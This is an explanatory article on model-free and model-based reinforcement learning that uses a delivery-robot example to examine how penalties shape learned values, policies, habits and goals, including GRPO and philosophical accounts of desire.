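# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning, and whether penalties can become goals

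## Reinforcement learning and the two ways of learning from a penalty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a score, which is positive for a reward and negative for a penalty. A learning rule then adjusts the agent to make higher total scores more likely. Model-based algorithms have a component that predicts what actions lead to, usually including rewards and penalties, and they use its predictions to choose actions or to train. Model-free algorithms learn from experience which actions to take, without a component designed to predict what those actions lead to.

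Model-free and model-based agents will both normally stop doing something that brings them penalties, but they may differ in what they have learned by then.

### States, rewards and values

At each step of its interaction with the environment, the agent observes a state, which describes its present situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a rule that determines the rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

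The reward is always a single number. Sutton and Barto (2018) insist in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that it is not an object or event in the agent's surroundings. They remark that "penalty" might be a better name for a negative reward. Here, "penalty signal" means the negative number that the training process delivers to the learner, and "penalised event" means the event in the world that triggers it.

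Suppose a delivery robot has two routes from its depot to a customer, each two steps long. The short route crosses a flower bed, where a sensor triggers a penalty signal of −10, and then gives a reward of +6 on delivery. The long route goes around the bed and gives a smaller reward.

| Route | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the flower bed | −10 | +6 | −4 |
| Long, around it | 0 | +4 | 4 |

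The return in the last column is the sum of the rewards from now on. Most algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The table uses γ = 1, which means no discounting. This choice doesn't affect which return is larger, because −10 + 6γ is less than 4γ for every γ between 0 and 1.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state, if the agent follows a certain policy afterwards. Values count only future rewards. After the robot has crossed the flower bed and received its −10, its current state has a value of +6, which is higher than the +4 at the midpoint of the long route.

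The agent does not start out with these values and has to estimate them. Many algorithms do so by means of a prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got plus what it now expects. In Q-learning, the best-known model-free algorithm, the estimate Q(s, a) for action a in state s changes after each step by

α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and α is a learning rate. The part in square brackets is the prediction error. Suppose that every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. On the first crossing the error is −10 + 0 − 0 = −10, and the estimate for the short route drops to −5. The delivery then produces an error of +6 and lifts the estimate for the second step to 3. If the robot keeps trying the short route now and then, the two estimates settle at −4 and 6, and the error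 at the flower bed becomes −10 + 6 − (−4) = 0. The sensor still delivers its −10, but the estimates already allow for it, and the robot learns nothing further. A robot that always picked the higher estimate would never make those further trips. After one crossing it would hold −5 against 0, take the long route from then on, and keep an estimate for the short route that is too low by one.

### The training process and the agent it produces

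Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise total reward over the long run. In the same passage they call the reward signal the primary basis for altering the policy. Only the second claim plainly describes how reinforcement learning works. The training process includes the sensor, the program that turns its firing into −10, and the learning rule. It produces an agent made up of a policy and any stored values or predictions the policy uses. Sutton and Barto also point out that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. An engineer could freeze the robot's stored numbers and disconnect the reward channel, and the robot would keep driving as before.

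So an "objective", in the textbook's sense, is the standard by which training changes the agent. Whether the finished agent represents this standard, or the −10, is a separate question. Writers in the field do not always distinguish training from the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on language models that act, includes adapting the policy to feedback in its definition of an agent, which makes learning part of the agent.

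### Learning with and without a model

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines model-free methods as those that learn a controller without learning a model, and model-based methods as those that learn a model and derive a controller from it. A model here is anything that lets the agent infer how the environment would respond, for instance by predicting the next state and reward from a state and an action.

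After enough trips, a model-free robot that uses Q-learning has a value of −4 for the short route and 4 for the long one, so it takes the long one. The −4 is a cached value, an estimate of return stored without the individual outcomes that produced it. It could come from a penalty of 10 followed by a reward of 6, or from two penalties of 2. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, divides model-free methods into value-based methods, which derive the policy from estimated values, and policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy's parameters to increase reward. A robot trained by policy optimisation may end up with no stored values, only a strong tendency to take the long route.

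A model-based robot stores the result and reward of each step separately. Its model predicts that the short route leads first into the flower bed, for −10, and then to the customer, for +6. The robot adds these to get −4, adds 0 and 4 to get 4 for the long route, and so also takes the long route. It can add up the rewards when it chooses, as the game-playing program MuZero does, or it can practise on predicted trips beforehand and then act from the resulting policy, as the program Dreamer does.

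In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) give a more exact definition with two requirements. First, the agent must have a model, which they define as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. An agent with a model can return to the same state as often as it likes and try a different action, while an agent without one must carry on from wherever its last action took it. Second, the agent must store a policy or value function for the whole range of states, which excludes a system that plans each move afresh over a learned model and then discards the plan. Sutton and Barto use the term more widely, for any method that solves the problem with models and planning. Their usage suits the subject of penalties better, because whether a prediction of the penalty takes part in the choice matters much more there than what the system stores afterwards. Moerland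 and colleagues also concentrate on predicting states and treat the reward as one extra number that is usually easier to learn. In an agent with a history of penalties, the reward predictor, which outputs that number, is the component to examine.

The contrast is older than its current names. Control engineers had long distinguished indirect methods, which first identify the system and then compute a control rule, from direct methods, which skip the first stage. The distinction took shape within machine learning in the late 1980s. Christopher Watkins, then at Philips Research Labs in England, had read a paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson on learning to balance a pole, and wanted a theory to explain why the algorithm worked. He recalls in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* that he found it in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a set of methods for computing the best policy from a complete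 description of the decision process. Watkins wondered what a small animal could learn if it lived inside such a process and did not know its structure. His simplest answer was Q-learning, which he described in his 1989 thesis. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) called the method model-free because the agent need not build a map of its domain, and proved that its estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. Sutton had combined learning with planning in a single system in 1990. Moerland and colleagues date model-based reinforcement learning as a field from that work, though they trace its principles back to Samuel's checkers program of the 1960s.

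Textbooks still organise the subject this way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats the split as the first fundamental distinction among algorithms. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a chapter each on value-based, policy-based and model-based methods.

Model-free and model-based learning can overlap, however, as Watkins and Dayan pointed out. If a Q-learner remembers its past episodes and learns from each one repeatedly, its policy approaches the one that is best for the recorded sample, and in the limit it does the same calculation as an agent that had built a model from that sample. A robot that kept a log of its trips and relearned from the whole log every night would fall between the two.

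### Habits and goal-directed action

Psychologists made a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. A stimulus triggers a habit more or less automatically, while a goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action leads to and what that outcome is worth. Experimenters tell the two apart by changing the value of the outcome after training. In a 1981 study that Sutton and Barto describe, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then retracted the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. A day later they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer released anything. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start, although pressing had never led to nausea. Adams repeated the experiment in 1982 with different amounts of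 training. The treatment sharply reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but made little difference after 500.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) connected these findings to the two families of algorithm. A cached value for pressing has no link to the pellet, so devaluing the pellet cannot lower it until the rat presses again and experiences the result. A search through a model predicts that pressing will produce a pellet and uses the pellet's current value, so pressing falls at once. The paper proposed that the brain runs both systems, with caching in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, and search in a circuit around the prefrontal cortex. Lesion studies fit the proposal. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation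 even after long training, while damage to part of the prefrontal circuit removes the sensitivity even after moderate training.

On this account, the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action. In simulations, the search system was more certain early on because it makes better use of scarce experience. The cache later became more certain for the lever press, because each step of search adds some error. The search system remained more certain for the final action before the food, and in tasks with two actions and two different rewards. Daw and colleagues stress that both systems serve the same ends.

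Model-free and model-based learning map less neatly onto the brain than onto algorithms. Sutton and Barto note that some psychologists explain the devaluation results by model-free processes alone. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) proposed that the two systems run in parallel but exchange information early, with model-based evaluations shaping the error signal that trains the cached values. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine in rats that had learned to associate a cue with food. Once the rats had eaten their fill, their dopamine response to the cue fell quickly, without the new pairings of cue and devalued food that a pure cache would have needed. The case for two kinds of computation therefore looks stronger than the case for two separate brain systems that carry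 them out.

### The same route from different contents

Both kinds of learner go around the flower bed, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching. One robot may have only a tendency to choose the long route. Another may predict trampled flowers, a firing sensor, or the number −10, and choose its route based on that prediction. The returns of −4 and 4 are compatible with all of these possibilities, so they do not show which one a given algorithm produces, or whether any of them amounts to a goal of avoiding the penalty.

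The two ways of learning can lead to different behaviour when penalties change or stop. Suppose that the operator removes the sensor. The short route now returns 6 and the long one 4, though any penalty smaller than 2 would already have made the short route better. A robot that acts on a cached −4 will stay on the long route until it happens to cross the bed again, perhaps several times. A robot that plans with a reward predictor can switch on its next trip if the predictor has been updated. If the predictor still outputs −10, this robot also takes the long route. An operator who wanted faster deliveries would welcome the switch, but one who installed the sensor to protect the flowers would not. Developers face the same uncertainty when they release a trained system into a setting without penalty signals, because good behaviour under penalties does not by itself show whether that behaviour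 will last.

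## What a penalty is, and what it would mean to want or avoid one

Saying that the delivery robot wants to avoid its penalty assumes that the minus sign in −10 makes a difference to the robot, and that wanting to avoid something differs from having a habit of not doing it. The first assumption is open to doubt, because a designer can often remove every negative number from the training without changing which route the robot learns to take.

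### Removing the minus sign

Suppose the designer adds 10 to the reward for every step.

| Route | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the flower bed | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Long, around it | 10 | 14 | 24 |

No reward is negative any more, and driving over the flowers now gives a reward of 0. The long route still beats the short one by 8, so the best policy is the same.

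The same holds in a task that never ends. Adding k to every reward adds k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ) to the value of every state. With k = 10 and γ = 0.9, every value rises by 100. Every action in every state gains the same 100, so their ranking does not change. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) gives a short proof based on the Bellman equation. This equation says that the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the designer adds (1 − γ)c to each reward, adding c to each value keeps the equation balanced, because (1 − γ)c + γc = c. The advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, stays the same.

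Even the sign of a value depends on which reward the designer counts as zero. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that cycles through states A, B and C, receiving +3 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other moves. With γ = 0.99, the states' values are about 101, 99 and 100. If the agent first subtracts its average reward of 1 from each reward, the values become about 1, −1 and 0. B's value is then negative only because B is the furthest state from the next +3.

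Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. It gains meaning once there is a rule for combining rewards and a preference that the combined numbers express. They rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. Any other utility function that represents the same preferences differs only by a positive multiplier and an added constant.

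That result applies to whole outcomes, but rewards arrive one step at a time, and a constant added to each step adds more to a long episode than to a short one. Suppose the long route takes three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 4, and the designer subtracts 10 from the reward at each step to make the robot hurry. The short route now returns −24 and the long one −26, so the robot does best to drive over the flowers. Subtracting any amount above 8 per step has this effect. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes the extreme case, where every step brings the same reward. The agent then does best to prolong the episode if that reward is positive and to end it as soon as possible if it is negative.

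A negative return can also have a plain meaning when the agent is free to decline the task. If the robot can stay in the depot for a return of 0, it should accept the original job, where the two-step long route returns 4. If the designer subtracts 10 from the reward at each step of the job, the same route returns −16, and the robot should stay in the depot, where the return is still 0.

Müller and Kudenko also explain what a harmless shift would require. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This never changes the best policy, as long as Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends. Setting Φ to c/(γ − 1) in every other state adds exactly c to each ordinary step, but it adds c/(1 − γ) to the last one. The agent in effect collects the constant for all the later steps it will never take, so the constant gives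 the agent no reason to prolong the episode or cut it short.

### Baselines and groups of answers

Many learners remove the constant automatically. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, usually subtract a baseline from the return before each adjustment. A common baseline is the average return. If the robot tries both routes equally often, its average return is 0 under the original rewards and 20 after the designer has added 10 per step. Subtracting the baseline gives −4 for the short route and +4 for the long one in both cases. The adjustments are therefore identical, and no one could tell from the resulting policy whether the reward for driving over the flowers was −10 or 0.

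Developers of language models often use a method of this kind called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times and a grader scores each answer. The training program then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 gives them advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. These advantages stay the same if the scores are +1 and −1, or 0 and −1. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes the equivalence for any scheme with two scores. Switching from withholding a point to imposing a penalty therefore doesn't change the training, as long as everything else stays the same.

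The size of a penalty, like its sign, can have no effect on the advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that multiplying all scores by a positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged, unless the program adds a small constant to the standard deviation, as programs often do to avoid dividing by zero. In its example, one answer in a group of eight scores slightly higher than the other seven. With a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, that answer receives an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35 each, however small the margin. By the same arithmetic, a tiny penalty on a single answer has the same effect as a huge one. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a penalty matters again, but adding a constant to all scores still changes nothing.

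In this kind of training, a penalty is a score below that of the model's other attempts at the same prompt. If all eight answers receive the same score, even −10, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate that if a model answers correctly with probability p, a group of G answers will be all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Across 215,608 mathematics problems, they put the share of such groups at 44% for G = 8.

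### What the sign does while learning is under way

The results so far cover which policies are best and when updates are identical. An agent that learns without a suitable baseline, or from a small sample, can still learn a different policy when the designer adds a constant to every reward.

Suppose a robot learns by policy gradient with no baseline. It has a single parameter, its preference for the long route, and is currently equally likely to take the long or the short route. Under the original rewards, a trip on the long route raises the preference by 2 units, and a trip on the short route, with its return of −4, also raises it by 2. After the designer adds 10 to the reward at each step, a long trip raises the preference by 12 and a short trip lowers it by 8. The average update is still 2, but a robot that began with several short trips would now move far in the wrong direction. For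 large constants, the variance of the updates grows roughly with the square of the constant.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found that the zero point matters even when the variance does not change. They studied a choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates after unlikely actions. They compared two baselines that give the same variance, one slightly below the variance-minimising baseline and one equally far above it. All 15 runs with the high baseline reached the best option, but some of the 15 with the low baseline settled on the 0.7 option. A low baseline makes most results look better than expected, so the agent repeats whatever it has just tried, while a high baseline makes most results look worse than expected, so the agent goes back to the alternatives. In a simpler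 test with two options, rewards of 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the option with no reward, depending on the step size. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) builds on this finding and suggests that preventing premature commitment may be more important than reducing variance. It also shows that natural policy gradient can reliably reach the best policy if the baseline is the current policy's value.

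Q-learning has a similar weakness. Suppose the designer adds 20 to the reward for each step, the robot's estimates all start at 0, and it always picks the route with the higher estimate. If it tries the short route first, driving over the flowers gives a reward of +10, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the estimate for that route rises to 5. The estimate for the long route stays at 0, so the robot never tries it, even though its total reward would be 44, compared with 36 for the short route. Under the original rewards, the same first trip would lower the short route's estimate to −5, so the robot would try the long route next.

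*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to changing the agent's starting estimates. A negative constant makes untried actions look better than tried ones, so the agent explores. A positive constant makes it stay with what it knows, which is useful when it has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data. In a maze with a single reward at the far corner, subtracting a constant from every reward helped Q-learning more than a standard bonus for visiting rarely seen states. An agent penalized at every step may therefore explore more than one rewarded at every step.

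Müller and Kudenko show that if every estimate starts at Q₀, the first visit to an ordinary state raises the estimate only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. With Q₀ = 0, this threshold is 0, so a positive reward raises the estimate and a negative one lowers it. With Q₀ = 5 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, so a reward of +0.3 lowers the estimate, just as a penalty would.

The clearest evidence that rewards and penalties can have different effects in training comes from language models. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned only from its correct answers, each scored +1, and the other only from its incorrect answers, each scored −1. In theory, both versions have the same objective, because the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer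 add up to 1, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. Scores of 1 and 0 also differ from scores of 0 and −1 only by a constant.

The trained models nevertheless differed. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards alone improved its accuracy on the first try, but when it had more than eight tries at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Training with penalties alone kept its answers varied, and it generally solved at least as many problems as the original model at every number of tries up to 256. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how each update moves probability between tokens, the pieces of text that make up an answer. Rewarding a token takes probability from all the others, including good alternatives. Penalising a token passes its probability to the others in proportion to how likely they already were, so the penalties worked by drawing on what the model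 already knew.

Later work limits the finding. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that training on penalties preserved variety and gave better results on new problems, but concluded that models need both positive and negative feedback. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), penalties alone were enough mainly where the model was already strong. On logic tasks they preserved variety but left accuracy lower. *EAPO* (2026) found that either kind of feedback alone harmed performance on open-ended questions, and that reweighting negative examples had a much larger effect than reweighting positive ones. The two aims are mathematically equivalent, but finite training runs on them may not produce the same agent.

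### Moving towards and moving away

Several writers think that the difference between reward and penalty goes deeper than the speed or reliability of learning. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, points to what each of them does inside a network. Rewarding an agent for reaching juice strengthens the internal computations that led it there, and these may generalise into a tendency to approach juice elsewhere. A penalty weakens the computations behind the penalised act and discourages them in general. Two agents could therefore behave differently in new situations even if their training rewards favoured the same best policy. (Turner's wider argument, that reward is not what trained agents pursue, is a separate matter.)

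A baseline moves Turner's dividing line from zero to the expected return but doesn't remove it. If a robot expects 10 and receives 6, the update weakens whatever computation led to the 6, although the number is positive. Outcomes above the line still reinforce what the agent did, and outcomes below it still shift probability to things the agent didn't do. The results of Zhu and colleagues fit this version of the claim, but they measured variety and accuracy, not whether the models had acquired anything like an attraction or an aversion.

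Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, accepts that the distinction is not very meaningful if goals are reward functions, since it depends on how one normalises them. He thinks it becomes clear if goals are models of situations that the agent moves towards or away from. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, compares attraction and aversion to the way some simple organisms move, continuing in the same direction when things are going well and picking a new one at random when they are going badly. An attraction can lead to a particular place, while an aversion only rules places out. In an open field, one beacon that attracts people can bring them to a single spot, but it would take a ring of repelling beacons to hold them there.

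This difference doesn't show up with the two-route robot, because leaving one route means taking the other. If it had a hundred routes, a penalty on one would leave 99 to choose from, while a reward on one would single it out. The asymmetry comes from how many routes receive the unusual number. If 99 routes give −1 and one gives 0, the penalties single out the last route just as well, and adding 1 to everything turns this case into the one with a single reward. The organism's threshold for turning is also a kind of baseline, since it should turn when its present course is worse than a random new one would be. An agent that is rewarded for everything, but most for X, will still end up mostly doing X, because its action probabilities must add up to 1.

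This last argument assumes that the agent can try nearly everything. In a large world it can't, so it has to generalise from the small part it has tried. A badly placed zero could then keep it from ever finding X, much as the low baseline trapped some of Chung and colleagues' agents. Ngo and Byrnes are therefore right that, for limited learners, moving towards something can differ from moving away from something, but the designer's choice between −10 and 0 does not determine which of the two an agent learns.

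The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory seems to offer a natural zero. It assigns desirability to propositions, and a proposition that the agent already knows to be true has a desirability of 0. It follows that, if X has probability P(X) and desirability U(X),

U(not X) = −[P(X) / P(not X)] × U(X)

If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance of a penalty, and the news that it will receive one has a desirability of −9, then the news that it won't has a desirability of +1. Zero on this scale is the agent's present expectation. It separates good from bad and lets us say that one thing is twice as bad as another, but it moves as the probabilities change. A baseline equal to the average return works similarly. Neither makes the zero of the reward channel special, so an aversion to penalties must be an aversion to something other than negative numbers as such, perhaps to the event that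 sets off the sensor or to the particular signal that follows.

### Four things the robot might have learned

A robot that keeps off the flower bed after training may have an avoidance habit, a tendency to take the long route that does not depend on currently expecting a penalty. It may instead have an aversion to the penalised event, in which case it takes the long route because it predicts that the short route would crush flowers. Or it may have an aversion to the penalty signal, in which case it takes the long route because it predicts that the short route would bring the −10, and the flowers matter to it only as a cause of that number. A robot could also pursue the penalty, choosing actions because it expects them to bring the −10. Training with the original rewards would work against such a robot, since it would keep crossing the bed, but such a goal is at least conceivable.

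While the penalty is in force, the first three robots all take the long route. To tell them apart, the operator has to change something and let each robot learn about the change without retrying the short route. For example, the operator might carry the robot to the far side of the bed and let it drive around there. This is the revaluation test, which follows the pattern of Adams and Dickinson's experiments with rats.

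We can change the setup in three ways while keeping the delivery rewards at 6 and 4. In case A, the operator removes the bed, which also removes the penalty. In case B, the sensor is off, but the robot would still crush flowers. In case C, crushing flowers gives a reward of +10.

| What the robot has | Penalty in force | A: no bed, no penalty | B: flowers, no penalty | C: flowers pay +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
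| Avoidance habit | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| Strong aversion to crushing flowers | Long | Short | Long | Long |
| Aversion to the penalty signal | Long | Short | Short | Short |
| Pursuit of the penalty | Short | Long | Long | Long |

The robot with an aversion to the signal crosses in all three cases because it would not receive the −10 and the short route gives more reward. The robot with an aversion to crushing flowers crosses when there are no flowers, but when there are flowers, its choice depends on how strong the aversion is. Let w be the amount of reward the robot would give up to spare the bed. In case B, the short route is worth 6 − w and the long route is worth 4, so the robot takes the long route if w is above 2. In case C, the short route is worth 16 − w, so w has to be above 12. A robot that had copied its aversion exactly from the penalty would have w = 10, so it would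 spare the flowers in B and crush them in C. Case B is therefore the better test of whether a robot is averse to the event or to the signal.

Once the penalty is gone, a robot that cares only about penalties has no reason to prefer either route, so the last row of the table is based on the assumption that it takes the long one by default. If it also cared about delivery rewards, it would cross in all three cases to gain at least 2 extra points. Its crossing while the penalty is in force would be the telling observation, because crossing then lowers its return by 8.

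A habit and a strong aversion to crushing flowers look the same in cases B and C, and only case A can separate them. A robot that doesn't respond to a new payment may be acting from habit, or it may care about the flowers for their own sake. Staying on the long route in case A doesn't prove habit either, because the robot's reward predictor may still output −10 for the short route if the robot did not connect what it saw behind the bed with the trip from the depot. An operator who can read the predictor's output should check it before calling the behaviour a habit.

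The event can also be described in more than one way. The robot might be averse to crushed flowers, to soft soil under its wheels, or to the firing of the sensor. To test this, the operator could leave the sensor on and disconnect the program that turns its firing into −10. A robot that now crossed the bed would have been avoiding the number, while one that stayed away might have been avoiding the sensor's signal or something that happens before it. Replacing the flowers with plastic ones that also set off the sensor would narrow down the possibilities further.

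### Avoiding penalties and maximising reward

If the robot is averse to the penalty signal, it might still accept a −10 penalty when the reward is large enough to outweigh it, or it might refuse any route on which it expects a penalty. Cases A to C do not distinguish between these two kinds of aversion, because none of them includes a penalty.

A third route would distinguish a reward-maximiser from a strict penalty-avoider. Suppose it gives −10 on the first step and +20 on the second, for a return of 10. A reward-maximiser takes this route, since the long route returns only 4. A strict penalty-avoider stays on the long route and gives up 6 points. The operator should check the discount factor first. With discounting, the new route returns −10 + 20γ and the long one 4γ, so a reward-maximiser prefers the new route only if γ is above 0.625. With a lower γ, it would stay on the long route too,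 because the +20 comes later and is discounted.

On the new route, an observer could easily mistake a reward-maximiser for a robot that pursues penalties, because both would drive straight into the −10. If the operator removes the +20 and tells the robot, a reward-maximiser goes back to the long route, while a penalty-pursuer keeps driving into the −10.

If the designer adds 10 to the reward for every step, the rewards become 0 and then 30 on the third route, and 10 and then 14 on the long one. The reward-maximiser chooses as before. A robot that strictly avoids negative numbers has nothing left to avoid and may switch routes. Unlike maximising the return, strictly avoiding penalties therefore requires a zero point or some other way to tell what counts as a penalty. Training on returns alone gives the robot no particular reason to acquire one, though it might still do so if every penalty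 it met in training happened to be on a bad route.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) offers a way to describe the difference. It defines a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of experience, where a distribution gives the probabilities of different sequences of actions and observations. A hungry rat is indifferent between two ways of running a maze if they are equally likely to reach food. A strict penalty-avoider would be indifferent between all routes without a penalty, so it would need some further preference to choose between them. A reward-maximiser prefers a return of 6 to a return of 4 even if neither route has a penalty.

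### Criteria for goals and desires

Whether any of the four states counts as a goal or a desire depends on what those words require. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine set two criteria for goal-directed action in animals. The belief criterion is that the action depends on knowing that it causes the outcome, and the desire criterion is that it depends on the outcome's current value to the animal as a goal. Experimenters test the belief criterion by changing whether the action causes the outcome, for instance by delivering food whether or not the rat presses the lever. They test the desire criterion by devaluing the food.

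The avoidance habit meets neither criterion. An aversion to crushing flowers meets the belief criterion, because in case A the robot changes its route when it learns that the short route no longer crushes any. Testing the desire criterion would require changing how much the flowers matter to the robot. Offering it a reward for crushing them may not do that, just as paying a vegetarian to eat meat does not make the meat appealing. For a robot averse to the signal, cases A to C all break the link between crossing the bed and receiving −10, so they too mainly test belief. To test desire, the operator would have to make the number itself matter less, for instance by lowering the weight the robot's planner gives it. If both robots passed these tests, their avoidance would be goal-directed. So would the penalty-pursuer's behaviour, since the criteria do not exclude strange goals.

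Abel and Ho describe goals in similar terms and add that goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. If a gardener plants a second bed on the long route, a robot with an aversion to crushing flowers can immediately look for a way around it, while a robot with only a habit drives through it. Mixing two learned behaviours does not combine their goals. In their example, a rat has learned one path that collects a large cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two paths may take the rat straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals and work out a new path.

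Philosophers have often held that to desire something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition, the three states that involve a prediction would count as desires or aversions, but the habit would not. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder rejects this approach and identifies desire with a role in learning. On his reward theory, to desire something is to represent it in a way that helps produce a reward signal, and an aversion does the same for a punishment signal. He holds that desires normally lead to action and pleasure but are not defined by either.

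The reward theory gives rather different answers about the robot. If the robot itself recognises crushed flowers, and this recognition produces the −10 from which it learns, it counts as averse to crushing flowers even if it chooses its route purely from habit. If the sensor and the program that delivers the −10 are outside the robot, as in the standard formalism, it is harder to attribute the aversion to the robot. A planner that predicted crushed flowers and steered around them would not count as averse if its designers had switched off learning and no representation produced a punishment signal any more. To be averse to the signal itself, the robot would have to represent the −10 and treat that representation as a further punishment. It would count as pursuing the penalty only if the representation produced a reward signal, so being willing to drive into the −10 would not be enough.

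In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which search forward through a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. His question is about agency more than desire, but his argument suggests a way to divide the four states. A robot that follows a habit could be a minimal agent without having the flowers, or the −10, as its reason for taking the long route. A robot that searched ahead, predicted one of these and chose its route accordingly would be a candidate for having such a reason, whether it avoided the penalty or pursued it.

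The accounts disagree most about a robot that is still learning and acts on a cached value of −4. By Dickinson and Balleine's criteria, its detour serves no goal. On Schroeder's theory, the robot could already be averse to crushing flowers, provided its own recognition of them drives the learning.

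## What a penalty leaves behind in a model-free learner

Penalties can produce both a Q-learner's cached value of −4 and a trained policy's preference for the long route, but neither contains a penalty. The learning rule takes the penalty as a number and uses it to change other numbers, and the robot keeps only those other numbers.

### What Q-learning stores

Q-learning adjusts its estimate in proportion to the prediction error, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). The penalty enters only through the reward r, which the rule adds to γ max Q(s′, a′), the robot's current estimate of the best return from its new position. If the robot values the delivery at 6, the sum for a crossing is −10 + 6 = −4. The program adds the −10 and the 6 before it stores anything, so no later calculation can separate them.

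Now suppose the reward for crushing flowers changes to +10, as in case C. The short route now returns 16 and the long one still returns 4, but the robot's estimates are still −4 for the short route and 4 for the long one. If it always picks the route with the higher estimate, it keeps taking the long route, and its estimate for the short one never changes. Announcing the new reward wouldn't help, because the learning rule has no input for announcements. The operator has to make the robot cross the flowers. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first forced crossing gives an error of 16 − (−4) = 20 and raises the short route's estimate by 2.

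| Forced crossings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the short route | −4 | −2 | −0.2 | 1.42 | 2.88 | 4.19 |

After the fifth crossing the estimate exceeds 4, and the robot starts taking the short route even when it isn't picking at random. A robot that picks a route at random on one trip in ten would cross on about one trip in 20, so it would need around 100 trips to make five crossings. If the operator had merely switched the sensor off, the short route would return 6, only slightly more than the long one, and its estimate would need 16 crossings to overtake the long route's.

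### What a policy gradient stores

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, does without estimates of this kind. After a trip it changes the policy's parameters θ by

α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action the robot took, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. G is the return, usually minus a baseline. A positive G moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative G moves them the opposite way. The penalty's only role is to help set the multiplier G.

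In the earlier example of a robot with a single preference and no baseline, a penalised trip on the short route and a rewarded trip on the long one raised the preference for the long route by the same amount. Someone reading that preference in the robot's memory therefore cannot tell whether it came from a penalty on the short route or a reward on the long one.

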